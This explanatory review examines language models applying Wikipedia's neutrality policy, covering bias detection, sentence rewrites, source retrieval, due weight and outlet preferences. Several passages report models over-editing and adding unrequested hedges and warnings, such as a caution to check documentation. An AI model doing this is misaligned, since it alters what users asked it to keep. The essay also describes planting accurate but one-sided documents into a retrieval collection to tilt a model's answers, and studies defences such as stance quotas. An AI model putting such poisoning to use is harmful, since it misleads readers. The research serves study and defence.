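The threshold for flagging sentences matters more when checking a draft than a balanced test suggests, because most sentences in a decent draft are neutral. Suppose that one sentence in ten is biased, and that Sonnet 4.5 performs as it did with the explained policy, catching 68% of biased sentences and wrongly flagging 30% of neutral ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag 68 and wrongly flag about 270. About four in five flags would be false alarms, and a person or model acting on them would mostly be rewriting sentences that were fine.

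### Rewriting a sentence that is known to be biased

Ashkinaze and colleagues also skipped the detection step and gave GPT-4 the four language rules and 200 sentences that editors had found biased. The model rewrote the sentence directly in half of the runs, and in the other half it first critiqued the sentence under the rules and then revised it, a method known as constitutional AI. They ran both methods with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible, which gave 800 rewrites.

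They then compared the words GPT-4 removed from each sentence with the words the editor had removed, leaving out very common words such as "they" and "because". Precision is the share of GPT-4's removals that the editor also made, and recall is the share of the editor's removals that GPT-4 also made.

One of the sentences began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and added, in broken English, "especially because they think out of date". The editor only replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays". When GPT-4 rewrote the sentence directly, it also dropped "Unfortunately", but it changed the ending to "possibly because it is perceived as out of date", which removed "especially" and "think" as well. After a critique, GPT-4 changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and ended the sentence with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences".

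| Rewrite | Words removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | unfortunately, especially, think | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| After a critique | unfortunately, rarely, especially, think, date | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1 |

Both rewrites caught the word that mattered and changed a good deal else. The averages over all 200 sentences show the same pattern.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
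| After a critique | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| After a critique, with the extra instruction | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Direct | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct, with the extra instruction | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the four methods, precision was 0.37 and recall 0.79. GPT-4 usually found what the editor had found, but nearly two thirds of what it removed was text that the editor had kept. Asking for restraint helped only somewhat, and some of the needed removals disappeared along with the needless ones. (The direct prompt asked for minimal changes even without the extra instruction.)

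The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. Excluding very common words, the editors removed an average of 2.4 words per sentence and added 1.4, compared with 5.8 removed and 8.0 added by GPT-4.

Precision and recall both ignore added words, which are the bigger risk in grounded writing. In the Java sentence, the phrase about linguistic preferences affects neither score, yet it replaces a specific reason, that speakers find the language old-fashioned, with a vague one that the original didn't give. If the sentence had carried a citation, the source might no longer support it, and the neutrality rewrite would then violate the verifiability policy.

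It is less clear how often this happens. Two of the researchers read 48 of the rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14, but no invented facts. Most of the additions were hedges or needless mentions of another side. One rewrite of a sentence about a software feature added a warning that the level of support could vary and that readers should check the documentation. In another case, the critique method removed the word "noted" before a photographer's name but repeated the praise by adding that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

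Recent work on other kinds of text is more worrying. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models revising human essays from 2021 significantly changed the meaning, even when asked only to correct the grammar. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that people editing arguments tended to make self-contained changes that kept the meaning, whereas models scattered changes through the text and often altered what it said. Neither study concerned neutrality, but both suggest that language models generally over-edit, and that models newer than GPT-4 still do so.

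Detailed guidance can reduce unnecessary changes. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to neutralize English sentences from an extended version of the corpus, first with a bare request and then with a detailed definition of the policy and some examples. The fuller prompt raised BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches the editor's version, from 0.34 to 0.55. But the share of results that passed a classifier trained to recognize neutral style rose only from about 90% to 91%. Apparently the model could already identify roughly what to remove, and the guidance mainly kept it from changing the rest. However, the initial pass rate was so high that the classifier had little room to show an improvement.

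In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia editors who use language models also described output that was too positive or promotional for NPOV, and they reworked it heavily before putting any of it into an article.

### Readers prefer the model's version

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 crowdworkers in the United States unlabeled pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, which had been told to change little. The participants first read an introduction to neutral language and practiced on three sentences. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time, whether or not the model had written a critique first, and as more fluent 61% of the time.

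Participants who got all three practice questions right preferred the model at least as strongly, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. In a small follow-up, 20 people could also answer that there was no substantial difference. They did so 21% of the time and still preferred GPT-4 in most of the remaining choices.

There are several possible explanations for this. GPT-4 also tidied grammar and style, which may make a sentence seem more neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that training plays a part, because developers train models to produce text that people like. Bri offers another explanation in a review in Bayer and Bri (2026), *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, written for the Wikipedia community's newspaper *The Signpost*. The review suggests that editors may hold back when changing someone else's writing, to stay on good terms, even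 if a heavier edit would be more neutral. Crowdworkers see only the sentence and have no working relationship with its writer to protect.

Sometimes the crowd may also have been right. One article said that a clinic offering acupuncture and herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which states the benefit more firmly. GPT-4 wrote "provides services for" in its direct rewrite and "claims to treat" after a critique. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that both GPT-4 versions apply the policy better than the editor's, since neither asserts that the treatments work.

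"Provides services for" seems better. "Claims to treat" is more doubtful, because "claims" is a loaded verb. In their prompt, Ahamed and colleagues used "claims to cure cancer" as an example of a violation and gave "is used to treat cancer" as the correction. By that standard, GPT-4 introduced a new fault while fixing another.

The researchers also side with the model on a wrestler's "gimmick", a word that the editor kept and that GPT-4 changed to "persona" in one version. "Gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for a performer's character, though it sounds dismissive to an outsider. An editor who knew the subject had good reason to leave it in. The crowdworkers, as the researchers acknowledge, stood in for Wikipedia's readers, and in cases like this readers' preferences are a poor guide to what a specialist community wants.

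### What agreement with an editor can show

All of these scores count one editor's decision as the right answer, which is an obvious weakness. The editor made that decision on one day between 2004 and 2019 with the whole article in view, while the models saw only one sentence. Johnson and colleagues warn against judging edits in isolation, because neutrality on Wikipedia builds up over many edits by people with different views. They give the example of calling someone a dictator, which may be biased in one article and an accurate summary of reliable sources in another.

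Some of the labels look odd when the sentences are read out of context. One sentence labeled biased says that people "can see far over the great plains of illinois" on a clear day, and it is hard to guess what the editor disliked. Neutral labels can be wrong too. The corpus counts "treats many types of health conditions" as neutral because an editor wrote it, so a model that objected to it would be marked incorrect.

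Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of sentences that a model judges correctly and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Measured accuracy counts cases where the model and the label are both right, and cases where both are wrong and so agree. The corpus's builders estimated that 94.4% of the changes it marks as bias-related really were. To allow for this, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly flipped 5.6% of the biased labels, and average accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%. But they did not flip any neutral labels. If 10% of all labels were wrong, a measured accuracy of 64% would mean a true accuracy of 67.5%. If 20% were wrong, it would mean about 73%. A perfect model would score 64% only if 36% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels can therefore make a model look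 less accurate than it is, but they are unlikely to account for most of the shortfall.

People also find bias hard to detect. In a 2013 experiment by Recasens and colleagues, crowdworkers asked to pick out the one biased word in a Wikipedia sentence succeeded 37% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the models' accuracy, because finding one word among twenty or so is a different task from choosing between two labels, where guessing scores 50%. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may do better than random individuals and worse than expert editors, but they tested neither group on the labeling task.

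So a score of 64% or 69% measures how often a model agrees with whichever editor made the change, not how often it is right about neutrality. Comparisons between models or prompts are more reliable if they were tested on the same sentences, because faulty labels usually hide real differences rather than create false ones. The labels also can't account for why ChatGPT 3.5 flagged too much while Mistral-Medium flagged too little.

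A better baseline would be a panel of experienced editors who label the same sentences independently, ideally with the article open. If two such editors agreed only 70% of the time, a model at 69% would be doing about as well as could be expected, but if they agreed 90% of the time, it would be far behind. Ashkinaze and colleagues call such a panel the ideal baseline but say the editors would be difficult to recruit.

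## Choosing sources: reliability, balance and due weight

Even a model that applied the neutrality rules perfectly could only report the views in the sources it received. In a RAG system, those sources depend on the wording of the query, the collection, the relevance ranking, any reliability filter and the limit on the number of passages. The system can select sources this way without anyone asking which views the paragraph should cover.

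For the drinking-age paragraph, the queries "effects of the drinking age on road deaths" and "why 18-year-olds should be allowed to drink" would probably retrieve different parts of the dispute, because the first resembles traffic research and the second resembles campaign writing. The search can return only what is in the collection. Ranking by relevance also doesn't ensure that both sides appear near the top, since a passage defending the age limit can match the same query as well as a passage attacking it.

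Limiting how many passages the model receives can remove one side entirely. Suppose a search finds 20 equally relevant passages, 14 defending the current age and six opposing it, and the model receives five. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five, 2,002 contain only defending passages and six contain only opposing ones. If the five were chosen at random, the model would therefore receive only one side about 13% of the time.

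Retrieval rankings can exaggerate an imbalance in the collection. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searched biographies of historical figures, about 75% of them men. Their questions asked for notable people in various occupations without specifying sex, but the top-ranked passage was about a man 90% of the time.

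### Reliability lists as filters

Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources looks like a ready-made reliability filter. Editors have kept the list since 2018 and settled each source's rating by public discussion, according to Wikipedia's *Perennial sources list*, an article about the project. The five rating categories include "generally reliable", the highest, and "marginally reliable", for sources that are usable only in certain circumstances. Editors should normally avoid "generally unreliable" sources, and Wikipedia generally prohibits "deprecated" ones.

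The page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly. They did not intend it as a list of pre-approved or banned sources, though a developer could easily write a program that drops everything below its top category. A specialist journal on traffic safety may be missing because nobody ever questioned it. A filter that admits only listed sources would discard that journal, and one that blocks only badly rated sources would let through any website too obscure to have a rating.

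Many entries in Wikipedia's perennial sources list also come with conditions. Editors have no consensus on whether the online magazine *Salon* is reliable, but they consider it biased or opinionated and say that writers should attribute its statements. They rate the site *Science-Based Medicine* as generally reliable but note that it is not peer-reviewed. For the drinking-age paragraph, a *Salon* column might be a fair source for a named critic's opinion but a poor one for the number of road deaths, a distinction that a yes-or-no filter would lose.

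It makes more sense to attach the rating and its conditions to each passage, so the writer can decide how to use it. A possible drawback is that a model writing the text can favor some outlets by name, even when the content is the same.

A reliability filter can also change the balance of views. Suppose 14 passages defend the age limit and six oppose it. If the filter removes four of the six because they come from campaign groups, along with one of the 14, it leaves 13 passages for the limit and two against. The remaining passages may reflect the research more accurately, but the filter has also removed the best evidence of what the campaigners argue.

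### True documents that tilt the answers

Filtering for accuracy can't fix a one-sided set of sources if every document in it is accurate. To study this problem, Yang and colleagues had a model write short documents on 42 topics, each arguing one side using claims from existing sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after review, judged all of them factually supported and clearly one-sided. The researchers then added documents from one side at a time to the collection and asked five questions on each topic.

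They measured the dose as a share of the argument documents on a topic. If a topic already has N such documents and the researchers add n, the share is

r = n / (N + n)

and they averaged this over the 42 topics. If the collection held 30 argument documents on the drinking age and someone added seven, the share would be 7/37, or 18.9%. This happens to equal the average at the experiment's highest dose, which was also seven documents per topic. Adding two would give a share of about 6%. The formula ignores the rest of the collection, where seven documents are a tiny fraction of some 52,000.

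Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question in three to five sentences, using only the five documents it received. A second model labeled the answers. If the five questions on the drinking age produced three answers for lowering it, one neutral and one against, the topic's stance score would be (3 - 1)/5 = +0.4.

With no documents added, the score over all the questions was +0.043. At the highest dose, it was +0.373 when the added documents argued for and -0.325 when they argued against. Each of these two scores comes from 209 usable answers, so the first means 78 more answers for than against, and the second means 68 more against than for. The effect grew steadily with the dose and was already visible at an average share of 6.4%, where the scores were +0.115 and -0.129.

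The ranking made the tilt worse. When added documents made up 18.9% of the documents being ranked, the five that the model received included an average of 1.74 added ones (35%) if these argued for the disputed point and 1.42 (28%) if they argued against it. The added documents may have ranked well because each was a compact argument on exactly that point.

Yang and colleagues' main correction is a stance quota. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral. The system then picks the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document, searching as far as rank 50 if it runs short of one kind. It fills any remaining places with the highest-ranked documents left. The table compares the quota with other methods at the highest dose.

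| How the system chose the five documents | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by relevance | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Top five, plus an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | -0.234 |
| Five with varied content | +0.197 | -0.148 |
| Quota of two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

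With the quota in place, the instruction removed most of the remaining bias when the added documents argued in favor. Random selection hardly helped, because the top 20 were already skewed.

The "varied content" row uses maximal marginal relevance, a standard technique that chooses documents one at a time. Each candidate's score is half its similarity to the query minus half its similarity to the closest document already chosen. Suppose the system has picked a passage on road deaths. Another passage on road deaths, with a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.7 to the first passage, scores 0.05. A passage on alcohol and brain development, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4, scores 0.15, so the system picks it. The content is more varied, but both chosen passages support the age limit.

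When the added documents took the "against" side, this technique let in fewer of them than the quota did (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99), yet the answers leaned further towards that side. The number of added documents evidently matters less than whether documents from the other side are included too. When the added documents took the "for" side, the difference between the two methods was too small to be clear.

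A score near zero still doesn't prove that any single answer is balanced, because five one-sided answers for and five against score zero, just as ten neutral answers do. A single paragraph on the drinking age would need to be neutral. Yang and colleagues have some evidence on the balance of individual answers, from the original collection with nothing added. The quota and instruction together raised an automatic rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while the ratings for accuracy and support from the sources barely changed. Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also rated the corrected versions higher for coverage on average.

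### Where the quota fails

The quota works only if the search finds documents of every kind. In 10 of 420 cases, all on standardized testing or selling birth control without a prescription, the search found no neutral document in the top 50. On one birth-control question, a third document in favor filled the empty place, and the answer was also in favor. All five documents were genuine, and the classifier had labeled them correctly.

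The classifier also mislabeled at least one of the five chosen documents for 30.5% of the questions when the planted documents argued in favor, and for 23.3% when they argued against. On a question about electronic voting machines, it labeled two documents as opposed because they used words like "disaster", but they were attacking online voting to defend the machines. As a result, the model received four documents in favor and none against, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four. A defense of the American drinking age that condemned Europe's lower limits might confuse the classifier in the same way.

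### The small lean that remained

Yang and colleagues repeated the highest dose with four other models and gave them all the same documents. The table shows the scores after both corrections.

| Model | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.063 | -0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.045 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.053 | -0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.058 | +0.043 |

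When the added documents argued in favor, all four models' answers still leaned slightly that way, by 9 to 13 answers out of roughly 200. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for every model except DeepSeek, where it just touched zero. When the documents argued against, no model's answers clearly leaned either way.

The researchers suggest three possible causes, which they have not yet tested: the models' own leanings, the way the grading model applies its labels, and differences in style between the documents for and against. Models may also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. "For" means lowering the age if the question asks whether to lower it, but keeping the age if the question asks whether to keep it. Rewording half the questions to swap the two sides would test for this tendency.

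Across the four models, the mean score was +0.055 with supporting documents and +0.006 with opposing documents. These figures would fit a constant lean of about +0.03, from the models or the grader, combined with an effect of about 0.025 in the direction of the added documents. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish this split, but it suggests that the lean need not have a single cause.

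### Leanings in the collection and the search

Yang and colleagues planted documents, but an ordinary collection can also be slanted unintentionally. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted treatments that regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. They identified six kinds of discourse from patterns of word use, then supplied texts of each kind to four models. The models' answers usually became more similar to the supplied texts in both meaning and wording. For texts promoting the disputed treatments, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Similarity fell in only 5 of 48 comparisons.

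The increase in similarity is weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues' scores. The models were instructed to use only the supplied texts, so some increase was almost guaranteed. An answer can also share a text's vocabulary while contradicting its conclusion.

A follow-up by Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found the same effect at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. In the same study, telling GPT-4o-mini to stay strictly neutral made its answers less similar to the slanted texts, but changed their wording more than their meaning. An editor who checks only for loaded words might therefore overestimate the instruction's effect.

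Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, had tighter control over their collection of 64,142 sentences, which they could divide into stereotypes, such as "women don't know how to drive", and reversed versions, such as "men don't know how to drive". They then asked questions that had no answer in the text. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which was the secretary. The correct response is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the percentage of answers that fit the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it.

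On questions about gender, the bias score rose for all 16 models when the search drew on stereotypes. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B had almost no bias without documents (-0.45) but scored 12.21 with these documents. With the reversed sentences, the score fell for 13 of the 16 models. The documents had much less influence when the question included enough information to settle it. A dispute like the one over the drinking age is closer to the questions that lacked this information, where the choice of documents matters most.

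The search method also affected the output, but as with the varied-content method, retrieving fewer slanted documents did not reliably make the output less slanted. From the full collection, a keyword search returned the smallest percentage of stereotypes (46%) and one of the vector searches returned the largest (59%). Yet GPT-3.5's bias score was higher with the keyword search (17.41) than with that vector search (9.77).

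Zhang and colleagues also tried several corrections. One way of prompting removed GPT-3.5's bias but more than tripled that of the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B. Having another model rewrite the documents as a short neutral summary reduced the bias of all four models tested. This would be a problem for an encyclopedia, because the writer would be citing originals it had not seen.

### Correcting one slant with another

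The encoder that turns text into vectors can have a slant of its own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, trained versions of one encoder to retrieve anything from mostly liberal to mostly conservative documents. Each model then received one document and had to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. On their scale, -1 is fully liberal and +1 fully conservative. The results fell close to a straight line:

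output lean = s × lean of the retrieved documents + a constant

The slope s measures how strongly the model responds to its documents. The constant is the lean that would remain if the documents were neutral overall.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the original encoder retrieved documents with a lean of -0.43, and the output leaned -0.50. The output reached zero only when the documents leaned +0.40. A line through these two points gives a rough estimate that neutral documents would have left a liberal lean of about -0.24, compared with -0.85 when the model had no documents. The document lean needed to bring the output to zero ranged from +0.53 for Mistral 7B to -0.22 for Gemma 2 27B.

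Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with several documents at once. Their political collection had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and the search leaned only slightly liberal (-0.12). With five documents, all four models still leaned liberal, from -0.135 for Gemma 2 9B to -0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on the documents near the top of the list, while Qwen relied on the documents more evenly.

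Their correction is a reranker that estimates how much each position influences a given model, then looks for an order that keeps the documents relevant while bringing the predicted lean close to zero. With five documents, Qwen's score went from -0.42 to -0.04 and Mistral's from -0.365 to +0.08, with some loss of relevance. Gemma's score hardly changed, though the model also refused about a third of the questions before the correction.

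Both experiments forced the model to pick a side, whereas an encyclopedia article can describe both sides. Both corrections also offset a model's lean with sources that lean the other way. That may be acceptable when users see only the answer, but an article cites its sources, so readers would find a selection skewed to suit one model. The editors would also have to redo the adjustment whenever they changed models.

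### Equal numbers and due weight

The stance quota and the reranker are both designed to reach a score of zero, but due weight requires equal space only when the views are about equally prominent in reliable sources. That is true of some questions in the drinking-age dispute but not others. Whether people who can vote should also be able to buy a beer is a moral question that no study can settle. If reliable sources divide fairly evenly on it, two passages for each side is a reasonable selection.

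Whether the age limit reduces road deaths is a question for research. Suppose that 18 of 20 reliable studies find that it does and two find no effect. The quota would still supply two passages on each side and one neutral passage. The dissenting studies would make up 10% of the literature but supply 40% of the passages given to the model, which might well write that researchers are divided. Each citation would be accurate, but the paragraph would create a false balance by presenting a minority finding as equal to the majority one.

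Yang and colleagues' instruction would not necessarily prevent this. They tell the model to reflect both sides "if the question is genuinely contested", but a model given two passages on each side has little basis for deciding whether it is. The problem would be worse with the COVID-19 collection, which has 991 articles in line with international health standards and 116 that promote disputed treatments. An equal quota would greatly overstate the support for those treatments. This is not a fault in the experiment, because Yang and colleagues chose questions with no widely accepted answer, but someone has to decide whether a question is contested before switching the quota on.

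Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who now criticizes it, objects to letting reliable sources set the weight. In an essay from the series *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, he argues that people who invoke "false balance" favor some views regardless of how common each view is among the public. The objection has some force, because whoever decides which sources are reliable also partly decides which views get space. But weighting by public opinion would make the account of road deaths depend on polls rather than traffic research. Polls seem a worse basis for a factual claim, though they are good evidence of what the public thinks about the law.

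A proportional quota is the obvious alternative to an equal one, but it would need information that a search does not provide. The simplest version would count the documents for and against in the collection, which would make it easy to manipulate. If the collection held 15 documents on each side of the drinking-age debate and someone added seven against, the share against would rise from 50% to 59%, and the quota would shift with it. An equal quota resists this kind of manipulation because it ignores the counts.

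A proper rule would have to estimate how prominent each view is in the reliable literature as a whole, not just in the collection. It would have to give a review of 50 studies more weight than a single study, and avoid counting ten news stories about one study as ten independent sources. It would also need to weigh each claim separately, because opponents of the age limit could be a small minority of commentators on road deaths but about half of those on fairness. Finally, it would need to include views that belong to neither side, such as a proposal to let 18-year-olds drink beer but not spirits.

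Five passages are also too few to represent most proportions. Each is 20% of the total, so a view with 10% of the literature gets either twice its share or nothing. The finished paragraph can match the proportions more closely, since 10% of 150 words is 15 words, enough for a short clause. It therefore makes sense to choose the passages separately from deciding how much space each view gets. The model needs at least one good passage on every significant view to describe it accurately, even if that view gets only one clause.

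The weights can come from sources that describe the state of the debate, such as a recent research review. For the drinking-age paragraph, an editor could read two or three such sources and write a short note for the model on which findings most researchers accept, which remain disputed, and where the disagreement is about values. A stance quota could still ensure that the model has material on each side, and the editor could add an instruction to the note not to treat equal numbers of passages as equal support.

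## Learned leanings that remain when the sources are fixed

The model's learned prior can still influence the drinking-age paragraph even when the model has the nine rules, five sound passages and an editor's note on how much weight each view deserves. The prior can affect the order of the points, what the model leaves out and the wording, such as whether the law "saves" lives or "is associated with" fewer deaths. It can also lead the model to rely on one passage more than another, perhaps because of the outlet named on it, to add something from memory, or to replace a passage's claim with one it remembers.

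### A simple model of a lean

Some arithmetic shows why balanced sources need not produce balanced text. This is an illustration, not a finding. Let p be the probability that the model picks one of two acceptable framings, such as giving road safety the last word, and suppose that

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w × e

The left side is the log-odds of that framing, which is zero when both framings are equally likely. On the right, b is the model's prior lean, e is the balance of the evidence in the documents, and w is how strongly the model responds to that evidence. If the documents are evenly balanced, e is zero and the second term disappears, so a model that follows its documents closely would show the same lean as one that barely uses them. With b = 0.4, p is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, in both cases.

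An editor would need around 200 drafts, each with one such choice, to reliably detect a 60% tendency. But a paragraph contains many choices. If it had six, all independent and with the same lean, the favored side would win at least four of them in 54% of drafts, and the other side would do so in only 18%.

### Framing the same articles differently

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, came close to testing the case where e is zero. They gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked for a summary. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary was left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, where an even mix would be 33% of each.

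| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which may misjudge plain factual sentences. The differences between models are better evidence, because every model received the same articles and the same classifier scored all the models. These differences are consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that models erred in opposite directions when labeling biased sentences.

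The shortage of centrist text is more doubtful. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found the reverse with nine models, whose summaries and ratings of articles both collapsed toward the center. Each team used its own automatic measure, so one or both results may reflect the measure rather than the models. A pull toward the center would still be a lean, and a model with one might present a well-supported finding on road deaths as one opinion among several.

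Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer. The prompts hardly changed how well a summary preserved the articles' attitudes toward the people and organizations they mentioned most, and they made all three model families leave more people and organizations out of their summaries. An instruction to be fair could therefore lead a model to leave a named critic out of the drinking-age paragraph.

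Two studies point to similar changes in tone and emphasis, but the evidence is weaker. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews, for example from neutral to positive, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries. One small model did so in 34.5%. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets. The better summaries were closer to left-leaning than to right-leaning coverage of the same events. This could reflect a lean in the models, but the original reports may already have been closer to the left-leaning coverage.

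The largest study of this kind is more reassuring. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the tools built into three web browsers. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 94.7% of the time, and roughly three in ten slanted articles got a more neutral summary. However, the tools toned down 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans and only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal (34.9% and 33.3%).

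Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how the articles expressed their views. Open praise, for instance, may be easier to remove than criticism made through a choice of facts. That can't fully explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarized the same articles. Microsoft Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally. The extra asymmetry must come from Edge's model or its instructions.

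### Preferences for named outlets

A model's choice of passage can also depend on the source named on it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for source preference, the tendency to favor information because of the outlet named on it, with the content held equal. The tests covered news outlets, journals and online shops, but the news tests are the most relevant here.

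The researchers chose 60 news outlets, 20 for each political leaning. In one test, the model was given only the names of two outlets and ranked them by journalistic standards. In another, it was given two short articles on the same story, each labeled with an outlet, and picked one to publish. The researchers controlled for the order of the articles and compared every outlet with every other equally often. A model that based its choice only on content would therefore pick each outlet about half the time.

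The standard deviation of the outlets' win rates, the percentage of comparisons each outlet won, shows how strong a model's preferences are. It is zero if every outlet wins equally often. With 60 outlets, it can reach about 29 percentage points, which happens when the model ranks all the outlets and always chooses the higher-ranked one.

| Model | Names only | Articles with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
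| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Given only names, most models ranked them in a nearly strict order. The articles weakened this preference, but much of it remained in all but some models, many of them small. Models with strong preferences mostly agreed on the ranking.

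The origin of these preferences is unclear. The two Llama-based models in the table share a base model, so the large gap between them must come from later training. Khan and colleagues also searched ten large text collections for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts did not predict the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high.

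The researchers then tested the model on real news from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each of 3,855 events, the model received one article of each kind and picked one to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one run, showed them in a second, and in a third showed them with a warning against preconceived notions about outlets. In three further runs they swapped names between articles, for example putting a left-leaning outlet's name on the right-leaning article and vice versa.

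Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices tended to follow the names when these were swapped. Right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content may therefore be a preference for particular outlets. The warning had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

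Instructions worked better in the shopping test, where GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritize price, up from 48.4%. Perhaps it is easier for a model to apply a stated criterion than to ignore an influence, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

These results have two limits as evidence about writing under a policy. First, the prompt asked for a choice based on journalistic standards, and an outlet's reputation is arguably evidence of its standards. Second, the models picked one whole article, so the experiment did not measure whether a favored outlet's passage would get more space or a more confident verb in a paragraph that draws on five passages.

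### Reliability or brand

A reliability policy requires preferring some sources over others. Giving a medical journal and an anonymous blog equal weight on alcohol and health would break Wikipedia's rules. Khan and colleagues don't say whether the preferences they found are desirable, but some of their results help distinguish judgments of reliability from bias toward a brand.

A preference based on reliability should depend on the subject, as a sensible editor's would. When the researchers labeled papers with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, models chose that journal 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. The preference should also depend on the claim, as with the *Salon* column.

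The way a source's label is written can change a model's response to it, even though the wording has no bearing on reliability. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its social media handle. Some models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the label gave the founding year or the number of years since.

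An editor could test for brand bias by running the same job twice, swapping the outlet names on two passages in the second run. The draft should not change much apart from the attributions if Wikipedia's editors give both outlets the same rating, but the policy may call for a change if the ratings differ.

One possible precaution is to judge reliability before writing starts, replace each outlet's name with a description such as "peer-reviewed review" or "campaign group report", and restore the names in the citations afterwards. Yang and colleagues gave their models only numbered body text without titles, so outlet labels can't explain the small lean that remained after balancing. However, the model has to be told who holds an opinion in order to attribute it, and the text of a passage often reveals the outlet even when the name is hidden.

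### When a page contradicts memory

The learned prior also includes remembered facts, which can conflict with a supplied page. In May 2024, a search engine's AI generated advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that each answer faithfully repeated a retrieved page. One page was a forum joke and the other was satire.

Earlier experiments gave different results on how often models follow a page that contradicts their own answers. In one, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the page about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the false passages. The first experiment swapped one name in an existing text, which left clues that the new name was wrong. The second used fluent passages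 written to support the false answer.

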